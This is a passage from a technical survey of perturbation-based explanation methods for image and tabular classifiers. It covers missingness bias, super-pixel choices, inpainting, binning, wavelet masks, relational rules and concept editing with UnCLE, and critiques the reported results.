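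When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of the patches at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the image covered, the new predictions had little to do with the original subject. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least important patches first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused much of the change. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random pixels produced similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also removes less information, since people could still roughly recognise a photograph that was blurred all over.

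To test how the filling colour affects LIME, Jain and colleagues explained each prediction eight times, with a different colour each time. They compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than randomly generated ones. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because LIME used only 1,000 masks for 196 patches.

This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's finding that fixed colours make almost no difference. They measured how far the probability falls on average over many masks, while Jain and colleagues measured which patches rank highest. Black and white can lower the probability by the same amount on average but rank the patches differently.

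Jain and colleagues also ran an ablation test, which removes the patches that an explanation ranks highest and measures how soon the prediction changes. The prediction should change sooner with a good explanation than with a bad one. They tested ResNet-50 with four explanations of each photograph: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the vision transformer and one generated at random. All four changed the prediction at about the same rate, so anyone who uses this test on such a network can't tell a real explanation from a random one. This doesn't prove that ResNet-50's own explanations are worthless, since the black squares also distort the test.

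With a vision transformer, patches can be removed without filling the gap. The model first turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues drop the tokens of the missing patches, and the remaining tokens keep their positions. With this method, ViT-S mostly kept its prediction when large parts of the photograph were missing, and when the prediction did change, it usually changed to something related. In the ablation test, the model's own explanation now did best, the one from its twin with a different seed came second, and the random explanation had little effect.

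One reported advantage, that explanations from dropped tokens agree perfectly across filling colours, is trivial because the method uses no colour. The ablation result is more convincing, as is a check in which Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. Retraining changed ResNet-50's behaviour a lot but hardly changed ViT-S's, so missing tokens apparently didn't disrupt ViT-S much even before retraining. Part of the benefit comes from the architecture, since black patches also disrupted ViT-S less than ResNet-50.

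Dropping tokens works only on models that use tokens, and it requires access to the model's internals. It is also inexact with super-pixels, because Jain and colleagues drop every token that a removed region touches, which removes slightly more than the region. Retraining convolutional networks with missing patches made the explanations distinguishable again, but the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may work differently from the one the user wanted to understand.

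### Conditional and marginal expectations

SHAP faces the same problem in a more general form. Since f has no output for an incomplete input, SHAP computes f(S) by averaging over possible values of the missing parts. There are two ways to do this:

conditional: f(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

marginal: f(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

X is a randomly drawn case, x_S stands for the known values of the case being explained, and R contains the remaining inputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known values. The marginal version takes the missing values from any case and combines them with the known ones, even if they would never occur together. In the example of the moving company, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it used the conditional version, and Kernel SHAP used the marginal one, which is much easier to compute.

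An invented model shows what is wrong with each. Unlike the ministry's model, it takes survey answers directly. It uses two answers, whether a household has electricity and whether it has an electric cooker, to predict whether the household is above the poverty line. In the survey, 40% of households have both, 10% have only electricity and 50% have neither, so no household has a cooker without electricity. The model returns 0.9 for every household with electricity and 0.1 for those with neither.

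This leaves open what the model returns for a cooker without electricity. Suppose model A returns 0.1 and model B returns 0.9. The two models agree on every household in the survey, but their attributions for a household with both electricity and a cooker can differ:

| | Electricity | Cooker |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, marginal | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model B, marginal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model A, conditional | 0.2 | 0.2 |
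| Model B, conditional | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The marginal version correctly shows that model A ignores the cooker. But it distinguishes A from B only by their outputs for a household that doesn't exist, about which the training data contained no information. The conditional version never uses that household, but it gives the cooker half of the credit in model A, as it did with lifting in the moving company's model.

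An auditor who wants to know what the model uses therefore has reason to prefer the marginal version, but a classifier can be designed to mislead it. In a 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminate on real records but give unbiased predictions on the artificial records that explanation methods generate, so the explanations look harmless. The attack depends on the artificial records being distinguishable from real ones, as the household with a cooker and no electricity would be.

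Filling a removed part of a photograph with a fixed colour replaces the whole distribution of possible contents with one chosen value, so it gives neither the marginal nor the conditional average. Using a patch from a random other photograph would correspond to the marginal version. The conditional version would require content that fits the rest of the picture, which takes a generative model.

### Better regions

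The simplest way to fix a bad cut is to let a person draw the regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an object or upload a finished outline, such as a radiologist's markings of lesions. The software then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no region crosses the outline. The user can also have either side divided more finely.

Hryniewska and colleagues added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and found that strong noise changed LIMEcraft's explanations less than LIME's. This is roughly what one would expect, because the hand-drawn outline stayed fixed while LIME computed new boundaries from each noisy image. They also asked 20 people to use both tools on five photographs. On average, the participants rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, with the largest differences on the placement of boundaries and control over the number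 of regions. They disagreed about whether they would use LIMEcraft in future.

The main weakness is that people outline what they expect to matter. Hryniewska and colleagues give the example of a lesion that the user doesn't notice and so doesn't mark. This is a problem for a method meant to reveal surprises such as the wolf in the snow. Regions outside the outline still receive attributions, but their boundaries are as arbitrary as before.

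*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses Segment Anything (SAM), a large model that outlines the objects in a photograph, to divide an image into regions. SAM often returns nested outlines, such as a car and its door. DSEG-LIME arranges these in a tree, discards very small ones, and explains the prediction with the top level first. A user who wants more detail can have the most important regions split into their parts. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun and colleagues, 2023) had already combined SAM's regions with Shapley values.

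Knab and colleagues compared SAM with the four older algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, with about 21 regions each. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions. An explanation consisted of up to three regions. The results for standard LIME were:

| Regions from | Prediction changes without the explanation's regions | Prediction survives with only those regions | Size of the explanation | Mean user rating (1 to 5) |
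|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |
| Quick-Shift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |

SAM's clearest gain is in the first column. When a guitar is one region, removing that region removes the whole guitar, whereas the older algorithms may remove only a piece and leave the rest recognisable. SAM's explanations are also larger, so deleting them changes a prediction more easily. But size can't account for most of the gap, because SLIC's explanations are nearly as large and do much worse. In the second column, SAM has no advantage over Compact-Watershed. Another test removes regions one at a time and tracks the model's confidence. There, SAM did worse than SLIC and Compact-Watershed with standard LIME but better than both with three newer variants of LIME.

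The ratings come from 87 people who each judged explanations of 20 photographs, and they chose SAM's as the best in 60% of cases. Compact-Watershed, which did best on malaria cells, came fourth of five. The participants judged whether an explanation made sense to them, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works. SAM never queries the classifier, so it outlines objects even if the classifier responds to a texture that several objects share.

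DSEG-LIME took about 28 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 for most of the alternatives. Knab and colleagues also warn that it may do worse than the older algorithms where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge. It still fills the removed regions with their mean colour. This may be less of a problem for a large object with varied colours than for a small uniform patch, but filling a clear sky with its mean colour will barely change it.

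### Better replacements

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) changes what replaces the removed parts of an image. It uses an *inpainter*, a network trained to fill holes in photographs with plausible content. Its variant of LIME, LIME-G, keeps the super-pixels and the regression but runs each masked photograph through the inpainter before passing it to the classifier.

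A photograph of a freight car shows why they thought inpainting was necessary. The classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered it to 0.39. Greying out much of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. Given such a result, LIME would assign more importance to the background than to the car. When the inpainter filled the same areas, the probability fell less in both cases, and it fell substantially only when the whole car disappeared.

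Agarwal and Nguyen then took 1,000 photographs of birds, removed the bird from each and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the original birds gave the correct species for the following share of the altered photographs:

| Filling | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting thus removes more than blur or grey, but less than noise. Unlike noise, it produces an image that looks like a photograph, which should reduce missingness bias. Agarwal and Nguyen added the inpainter to LIME and two other methods, and report that the new explanations were similarly or more accurate on three common benchmarks and less sensitive to arbitrary settings. One of these benchmarks checks whether the explanation covers the main object, so it would give a low score to an accurate explanation of a classifier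 that uses the background.

The inpainter works well when it has to replace an object with more background, but it fails when it has to fill in the background from the object. Given only a bird, it filled the surroundings with feathers and beaks. Agarwal and Nguyen avoid this problem in one of their other methods by only ever removing the object. LIME can't avoid it, because random masks remove the background as often as the object. Inpainting is also slow. At 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, 1,000 masks take more than three minutes, not counting the time to run the classifier.

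Newer image generators would probably produce better backgrounds, but they would worsen another problem. If half of the freight car is missing, a good inpainter completes the car. The probability then barely changes, and the missing half gets a low attribution even if the classifier relied on exactly those pixels. The conditional average has the same weakness, since parts that can be guessed from the rest of the picture appear unimportant. A grey patch avoids this problem but brings back the strange inputs that the inpainter was supposed to prevent.

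## What presence and absence leave out

A mask records only whether each part of the input is present, even when the regions are drawn perfectly and the removed parts are replaced realistically. An on/off format therefore has to reduce amounts (such as income), properties of a whole image (such as a sepia tint), and relations between objects (such as "above") to two values or leave them out.

### From amounts to bins

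LIME first divides a numerical column into bins, usually at the quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data. It then compares each sampled row with the case being explained and records a 1 if their values fall into the same bin and a 0 if they don't.

Sokol and Flach use the sugar content of food as an example, with boundaries at 40 and 80 grams per 100 grams. If the case being explained is a product with 70 grams, a product with 45 grams gets a 1 because it is in the same range. Sugar-free products and pure sugar both get a 0 because they are outside it.

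Both steps are many-to-one, so the input cannot be recovered from the result. Binning merges 45 grams with 70. Sokol and Flach accept this loss because people think in ranges such as "high sugar content", and a readable explanation has to simplify somewhere. The comparison with the case then merges the lowest bin with the highest, which is harder to defend because the two may have opposite effects. Ten columns with four bins each allow 1,048,576 combinations of bins, but only 1,024 masks.

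The attribution of a binned column therefore compares the case's own range with everything outside it. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019), a framework for building LIME-like methods from interchangeable components, gives the example of a value between 2 and 7. The attribution measures whether a value in that range raises or lowers the output compared with a value outside it. A rejected loan applicant who learns that her income range counted against her can probably guess that she should earn more. For blood pressure or the number of open credit accounts, it is less obvious whether the value should go up or down, and the attribution doesn't show which.

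Binning also adds randomness. LIME draws masks first and must then turn each mask back into a row of numbers for the model. For a 0, it picks one of the other bins at random and draws a number from a normal distribution fitted to the data in that bin and truncated at the bin's edges. The same mask can therefore produce different rows and different model outputs each time. Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a cause of the instability others had noticed in LIME. Their alternative is to sample complete rows first and compute each mask from its row, so the original row is still available. The sampler must then be designed to keep rows close to the case being explained, which drawing masks around the case had partly ensured.

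### The sample can decide the attribution

The merged bins cause a more serious problem when the surrogate is linear. Suppose a model's output depends on one column and is 0.1 in the low bin, 0.9 in the middle bin and 0.1 in the high bin. The case is in the low bin. A least-squares surrogate with a constant term then gives the column this attribution:

w = average output of samples in the low bin − average output of all other samples

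The result depends on how the other samples divide between the middle and high bins:

| Other samples in the middle bin | Their average output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.72 |

Every row uses the same model, case and bins. One analyst could still report that the column hardly matters and another that it dominates the prediction, without either making an arithmetic error. LIME's closeness weights don't prevent this if they depend only on the mask, because every sample outside the low bin then gets the same weight.

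Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, derive the general solution. With two columns, the surrogate g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ has to satisfy three equations:

b + p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ = average output over all samples

b + w₁ + q₂w₂ = average output over samples with z₁ = 1

b + q₁w₁ + w₂ = average output over samples with z₂ = 1

Here p₁ is the share of all samples with z₁ = 1, and p₂ is the share with z₂ = 1. Among the samples with z₁ = 1, q₂ is the share that also have z₂ = 1. Among the samples with z₂ = 1, q₁ is the share that also have z₁ = 1. The equations contain only shares and group averages, so variation in the output within a group does not affect the explanation.

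Sokol and Flach conclude that samples outside the case's bin in every column can influence only the constant b. This seems to be a slip, because those samples enter the average in the top equation, and a change in b forces a change in the weights. In the three-bin example, all the samples that moved the attribution from −0.08 to −0.72 were of this kind. The claim holds for a surrogate without a constant, but such a surrogate would give the column an attribution of 0.1, which is just the average output in the low bin and doesn't compare that average with anything.

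Because the equations use only group averages, the bin boundaries around the case being explained matter much more than any others, and dividing a column into more than three bins may bring no benefit. Sokol and Flach construct two different sets of bin boundaries that give the same explanation once six well-placed samples are added. A company that has to explain its own model could use this freedom to make an awkward column look harmless without changing the model.

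### Trees and raw values

In the three-bin example, the low and high bins have the same output, so an analyst could merge them into one attribute, "outside the middle range". Its attribution is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, regardless of how the samples are distributed. Sokol and Flach allow attributes made of ranges that don't touch. But the analyst must know the outputs before choosing the ranges, and quartiles are calculated without them.

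A decision tree places its thresholds so that the outputs within each group are as similar as possible. A tree fitted to the sampled values would split the column near the two boundaries and return 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for the three groups. The reader could then see that a moderate increase raises the output and a larger one lowers it again.

Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four public datasets, covering wines, breast tumours, Boston house prices and diabetes progression. They scored each method by how mixed the outcomes were within its groups. A tree needed 80 groups to beat 441 quartile groups on house prices, and 224 to beat 428 on diabetes. The comparison favours trees, because trees are fitted to improve this same score and were scored on the data used to fit them. Sokol and Flach also used the recorded outcomes instead of a black-box model's outputs. The results are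 still evidence that quartiles waste many of their groups on distinctions that make no difference to the outcome.

However, the tree has to split the raw values rather than the masks. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits trees to super-pixel masks, with a single tree covering several classes. For each leaf, the method then takes the photograph with the fewest regions switched off among those that reach it, runs the model on that photograph, and writes the output into the leaf. Explanations read from the tree's structure then match the model exactly for those photographs.

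This guarantee requires each mask to correspond to exactly one input. A photograph whose masked regions are filled with a fixed colour meets this requirement, but a binned table doesn't. In the three-bin example, the leaf "not in the low bin" contains some rows with an output of 0.9 and others with 0.1, so no single number is right for both.

Another option is to keep the linear surrogate but fit it to the raw values. Each weight is then a slope, the change in output per unit of the column. Sokol and colleagues warn that slopes are comparable only if all columns have the same scale, since a unit of income is not equivalent to a year of age. They also point out that LIME without bins is much less local, because it spreads its samples as widely as the whole dataset.

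A slope works well if the output rises or falls steadily, but it fails in the three-bin example. If the ranges are equally wide and the samples cover them evenly, the best straight line is flat, so the column gets a weight of zero although it alone determines the output. The line is also flat if all the samples stay inside the low range, since the output there is always 0.1. The slope can be nonzero only if the samples fall on both sides of a boundary.

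Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, measure a column's importance without bins or a straight line. Their method, CLIQUE, replaces the case's value in that column with a series of values from across the column's distribution, 25 in their experiments, and leaves the other columns unchanged. The column's importance is the model's average error on these altered rows minus its error on the original row.

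In one simulated dataset, the outcome is 1 if two variables both exceed −1/3, and 0 otherwise. When the second variable is below −1/3, changing the first doesn't affect the outcome, so the first variable's importance should arguably be zero. For those rows, its average absolute importance, on a scale where the largest value is 1, was 0.41 with LIME, 0.23 with SHAP and 0.01 with CLIQUE.

CLIQUE was designed to pass this test, and Bladen and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as a general ranking. LIME's result also depends heavily on its default settings. With a much narrower kernel, LIME recovered the pattern fairly well, but Bladen and colleagues know of no accepted way to choose the width when the right answer is unknown.

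CLIQUE measures error, so using it to explain a prediction requires the true outcome, and it doesn't show whether a value raised or lowered the output. It also averages over the column's distribution, which brings back the problem with the three bins. If the true outcome is 0 and a third of the replacement values fall into each bin, the importance is 0.27. If 80% fall into the middle bin and the rest give an output of 0.1, the importance is 0.64.

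The idea of trying a series of replacement values comes from individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot the model's output for one case against every value of a column. The plot shows directly where the output rises and falls, and it doesn't depend on how common each value is. But each column needs its own plot, and many readers would prefer one number.

### Sepia photographs

With a table, the analyst can return to the original numbers. With an image, the presence or absence of regions, called super-pixels, cannot represent a property of the whole photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on LIME, noting that super-pixels cannot explain why a model classifies sepia-toned images as "retro".

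Suppose we use LIME to explain two models' outputs for a photograph that is entirely sepia. The photograph has four equal regions, which show a gramophone, a typewriter, a top hat and an oil lamp respectively. The sepia model returns the share of the image's area that is sepia. The object model adds 0.25 for each of the four objects it recognises. Both return 1 for the full photograph.

| Regions left on | Sepia model, black filling | Object model, black filling | Sepia model, mean-colour filling | Object model, mean-colour filling |
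|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With black filling, each of the four regions gets an attribution of 0.25 for the sepia model. With mean-colour filling, each gets zero, because the mean colour of a sepia region is also sepia. A reader would take the zeros to mean that nothing in the photograph matters. The values of 0.25 are correct in the narrow sense that each region supplies a quarter of the sepia area, but someone who sees the gramophone and the typewriter highlighted will conclude that the model recognises old objects.

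With black filling, that conclusion would be right for the object model, which gives the same outputs as the other model on all 16 masks. A method that receives only the masks and the outputs must therefore return the same explanation for both models, whether it fits a line, computes Shapley values, searches for a rule, grows a tree or adds interaction terms. More samples don't help, since there are only 16 masks.

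Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating a surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled inputs and showing the estimate to the user. For the sepia model, this estimate is falsely reassuring, because the surrogate 0.25(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) reproduces every output exactly and so has perfect measured fidelity.

An analyst who ran both fillings would notice that the two models differ under mean-colour filling. This would suggest that something other than the objects is involved, but it wouldn't identify the colour, because under that filling the sepia model behaves exactly like a model that ignores its input and always returns 1.

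The same photograph in natural colours would distinguish the two models, because the sepia model would return 0 and the object model 1. None of the masks can produce this image, since black filling removes both the tint and the object, and mean-colour filling removes the object but keeps the tint. To generate the natural-colour version, the analyst would first have to think of colour as a possible reason.

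The ministry's poverty model could have the same problem. If most photographs of poor districts in its training data came from the dry season, the model might respond to the brownish tint of the whole image. A super-pixel explanation would spread that effect over fields, roads and roofs, and an official would probably conclude that the model relies on roofs.

### Tests with hidden cues

Real models do pick up such cues, so it matters whether explanations reveal them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that exists in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, as with the snow behind the wolves. The researchers added cues to image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and examined whether explanations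 would expose this reliance to a user who didn't know which cue to look for.

"Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested whether explanations can help people discover that a model relies on a spurious cue they don't already know about. The explanations were ineffective for this, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a cue when it didn't.

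The blur result is what we would expect from the sepia example. Blur has no region of its own, and filling a blurred patch with its mean colour barely changes it. But masking can't be the whole explanation, because Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't cover regions, and both did badly. Concept activation measures how a model's internal state responds to a concept for which the user supplies examples, and a user who doesn't suspect blur won't supply examples of it. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most affected a prediction. It may well return a list of blurred photographs, but the user still has to notice what they have in common.

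*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a spurious cue with those of models that don't, and puts different types of explanation on a common scale.

This is an easier test than the one a user faces. If the two sets of explanations differ, they contain some information about the cue, but a user normally has one model and no clean counterpart to compare it with. Even with both models, the user would have to work out what the difference means. When two models give the same outputs for every mask, as the sepia and object models do under black filling, their mask-based explanations can't differ.

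### Masks over waves instead of regions

An image can also be divided by scale. A *wavelet* is a wave-shaped pattern with a position and a size, and a wavelet transform expresses an image as a weighted sum of wavelets. Large wavelets describe broad areas, and small ones describe edges and texture.

In the simplest version, a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 6, 2 and 4 becomes four coefficients. The first is the overall average, 5. The second is 2, because the left half's average is 2 above the overall average and the right half's is 2 below. The third is 1, because the first pixel in the left half is 1 above that half's average. The fourth is −1, because the first pixel in the right half is 1 below that half's average. These coefficients determine the original row completely. Setting the last two to zero gives 7, 7, 3 and 3, which removes the fine detail but keeps the drop in the middle.

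A mask over wavelet coefficients can remove an object's texture and keep its shape, so it can distinguish a classifier that recognises cats by their fur from one that uses their outline. Super-pixels cannot separate texture from shape, because a cat's fur and body occupy the same region, so a super-pixel explanation highlights the cat for both classifiers.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this idea in a method called CartoonX. It belongs to a family of methods known as rate-distortion explanations, which look for the smallest part of the input that is enough to preserve the output. In simplified form, they solve

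minimise, over s: average of d(f(x), f(x_s)) + λ · Σᵢ sᵢ

Each sᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of coefficient i is kept. Random noise replaces the rest, and x_s is the image rebuilt from the result. The distortion, d, measures how much the output changes. The last term penalizes each coefficient kept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The explanation is the image rebuilt from the kept coefficients.

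This picture resembles a cartoon, with smooth areas and clear edges. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) explains that this happens because a few wavelet coefficients can represent smooth areas with sharp borders well. The same method applied to pixels gives a rough scatter of dots. The paper argues that the cartoons are easier to interpret and supports this with example images, which are weaker evidence than a user test would be.

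Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX changes the output less than competing methods while keeping fewer coefficients. This is partly because one coarse coefficient covers an area of a photograph that would take thousands of pixels. Kolek and colleagues consider the method most revealing for misclassified images, where the cartoon can show which shape the classifier misidentified. A successor, ShearletX, replaces wavelets with shearlets, which also have a direction and so need fewer coefficients to follow a curved edge.

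Wavelet masks do not solve the problem with blur, because blur is a lack of fine detail and a mask can only remove what is there. In a blurred background, the fine coefficients are already close to zero, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. Replacing them with noise does change the image, and a classifier that relies on the blur might respond, in which case the method would keep those coefficients. But they add almost nothing to the rebuilt picture, so the user would see no sign that the classifier relied on the blur.

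The explanation also cannot isolate sepia unless the transform separates colour from brightness. If it does, a single switch could turn the photograph grey and show that the model relies on sepia. But someone has to decide to include that switch, and each choice of transform makes some properties easy to remove and leaves others mixed together. Coefficients also have no names, so the user must look at the cartoon and put into words what the model relied on.

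### Relations between parts

Some models depend on how parts are arranged. Suppose a picture shows a red block above a blue one, and a model returns 1 only if red is above blue. The output is 1 when both blocks are present and 0 when either is masked. A second model that returns 1 whenever both blocks are present, in any arrangement, gives the same outputs on these inputs, so each block's Shapley value is 0.5 in both models. An interaction score correctly shows that the blocks matter jointly, but it can't show whether their order matters, because masking never moves a block. If the two blocks were swapped, the first model would return 0 and the second would still return 1.

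The same problem arises in tables when a model checks whether one column is larger than another. A bank's model might refuse every applicant whose debt exceeds her income. Two applicants both earn 25,000, but one owes 24,000 and the other 26,000. If both columns use a bin from 20,000 to 30,000, the applicants have identical masks, but the model accepts only the first. A surrogate returns one value per mask, so it must be wrong about at least one applicant. A tree trained on the raw values can only approximate the rule with a series of separate thresholds for income and debt. Adding the difference between the two columns as an attribute would fix this, but again the analyst would already have to suspect the relation.

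*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Johannes Rabold and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME with Aleph, a program that learns relational rules by *inductive logic programming*. Aleph takes positive and negative examples, described by logical facts such as "block A is red" and "block A is on block B", and searches for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones.

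LIME finds the regions that matter most for the prediction, and the method then lists their properties and the spatial relations between them. To test a relation, it swaps the two regions in the image and runs the classifier again. If the classifier still gives the original class, the altered image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. From these examples, Aleph might learn the rule that an image belongs to the class if it contains a red block on top of a blue one. The method can present this rule to the user as an ordinary sentence.

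Rabold and colleagues demonstrated the method on artificial images of coloured blocks, first with a single relation and then with towers, where several blocks have to be in the right order. The swap provides the evidence that a mask lacks, so the method can distinguish "red above blue" from "red and blue".

Aleph can use only relations that someone has defined in advance. If the vocabulary contains "on" and "left of" but not "larger than", Aleph can't produce a rule about size, and it may return another rule that happens to fit the few examples it has. Extending the method from blocks to photographs also looks hard. Swapping two blocks still gives a normal picture of blocks, but a house with its door above its roof resembles nothing in the training data, and a classifier may change its output only because the image is unfamiliar.

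## Editing concepts instead of masking regions

A *generative model*, which learns from examples to produce realistic text or images, can change an input in many more ways than swapping two blocks. The analyst names a concept, has the generative model produce versions of the input with and without it, and runs f on each version. The masks and the fitted surrogate g work as they do in LIME. Only the mapping function h_x changes, so a zero in a mask now marks a missing concept rather than a painted-over region.

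A generative model could produce a natural-colour version of the sepia photograph, which no mask can do, but only if the analyst thinks to ask for it.

### UnCLE

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) turns this idea into a general framework called UnCLE. They observe that LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE all work in three steps: define some yes/no conditions, generate samples for which the answers are known, and learn an explanation from the samples and the outputs of f. UnCLE replaces the first two steps and keeps the third.

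In the first step, a separate model extracts concepts from the input. For a film review, GPT-4o lists properties that a professional reviewer would care about, such as an exciting plot or believable characters. For a photograph, SAM outlines the objects. Each concept becomes a *concept predicate*, a function that returns 1 if an input has the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

In the second step, UnCLE samples masks over these predicates, and a large pre-trained model turns each mask into an input for f. Liu and colleagues use the language model DeepSeek-V3 for text and, for photographs, Blended Latent Diffusion, which repaints a chosen area of an image. In the third step, f runs on the new inputs, and the original algorithm uses the outputs to build its explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP return attributions for the concepts, Anchors returns a rule, and LORE returns rules and counterfactuals.

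UnCLE therefore keeps both assumptions behind super-pixels. Its concepts come from the input, and each is either present or absent. It mainly changes what "absent" looks like, which differs a lot between the two kinds of data. For images, UnCLE instructs the generator to integrate the selected area into the background, so the edit erases an object. This is still infilling of removed regions, but with better regions and a newer generator.

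Editing text is more ambitious and harder to control. Liu and colleagues prompt the language model for a sentence similar to a given one, but their published template has slots only for the dataset, its description and the list of concepts. If the template is complete, the model is not given the original review. It writes a new sentence of 5 to 20 words that fits the mask, so the subject, wording and length can all change along with the concepts.

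### Whether the edits do what the mask requires

An explanation from edited samples is worthless if the edits fail, because the surrogate would then learn from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues tested this on 250 sentences from each of four text datasets and on photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. They generated ten altered versions of each input and had a second model check them:

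| Data | Concepts | Checker | Edits that met the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Persons, places, organisations | Fine-tuned BERT, a small language model | 97.5% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | The same kind | Fine-tuned BERT | 98.1% |
| Film reviews | Extracted by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 97.7% |
| Fake news | Extracted by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 94.7% |
| COCO photographs | Labelled objects | YOLO11, an object detector | 98.1% |

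The reported average is 96.8%, though these five figures average 97.2%. A much smaller language model, Qwen2.5 7B, still reached 91% to 92% on the text datasets.

The result is most convincing for names and objects, where the concepts come from people and the checker is an independent model trained for the task. On film reviews and news, GPT-4o both chose the concepts and judged whether the new sentences had them, so an unusual reading of "believable characters" would go unnoticed. None of the checkers tested for changes outside the listed concepts, so a sentence with the requested exciting plot and unconvincing characters would pass even if it had also become angrier.

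### Comparing fidelity across different samples

According to Liu and colleagues, UnCLE improves the fidelity of the four methods by 56.8% on average. This seems to be an average of relative changes, because the absolute gains are smaller. The *coverage* of a rule is the share of samples that meet its conditions, and its *precision* is the share of those samples for which it predicts the model's output correctly. Coverage rose by 11.2 percentage points for Anchors and 9.5 for LORE, while precision rose by 13.0 points for Anchors and 10.6 for LORE. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, Liu and colleagues deleted the parts each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the original class fell. With UnCLE, the average fall was 16.4 points larger for LIME and 15.1 points larger for Kernel SHAP.

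Some of this gain comes from using larger parts. If each part is on half the time, a rule with n conditions covers 1/2ⁿ of the samples, so a rule about four words covers 6% and a rule about two concepts covers 25%. The reported coverage for BERT on film reviews is close to this, at 3.9% for Anchors and 24.5% with UnCLE. Deletion tests have a similar problem. Suppose the top-ranked of five objects in a photograph is a truck that fills 40% of the image. Deleting the top fifth of the objects removes 40% of the image, while deleting the top fifth of 40 equal super-pixels removes 20%.

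The gain in precision is harder to dismiss, since a rule with fewer conditions is normally less precise. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, the precision of Anchors rose from 75.4% to 93.1% while its coverage doubled. But a rule that keeps a whole object also keeps more of the picture, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of meaningful concepts.

For these comparisons, Liu and colleagues evaluated both versions of each method on samples changed at the level of features, such as masked super-pixels. They switched to samples changed at the level of concepts when they compared UnCLE with other concept-based methods. Fidelity here is the share of samples for which the explanation correctly predicts whether f keeps its original answer:

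| Model and data | Best earlier concept method | Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | All UnCLE explanations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 82.4% | 86.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, fake news | 75.4% | 82.3% | 87.3% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 83.4% | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 77.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

The earlier methods are TBM and LACOAT for text, and Explain Any Concept and ConceptLIME for images. The approach in the last column has an advantage because it combines attributions with rules and counterfactuals, while the baselines provide only one kind of explanation.

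These percentages can't be compared with the fidelity of ordinary LIME on masked photographs, because the two are measured on different inputs. An explanation that always predicts "same class" is useless, but it scores 90% if 90% of the edited photographs keep their class, and 50% on masked photographs if black patches change the class half the time. An explanation fitted to one set of samples is also at a disadvantage when tested on the other. Someone who wants to know how f treats realistic inputs has good reason to prefer the edited set, but a higher score on it doesn't show that the explanation better captures what f relies on. Deletion tests aren't decisive either. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) calls them proxies and points out that heatmaps with strong scores on such proxies have failed simple sanity checks.

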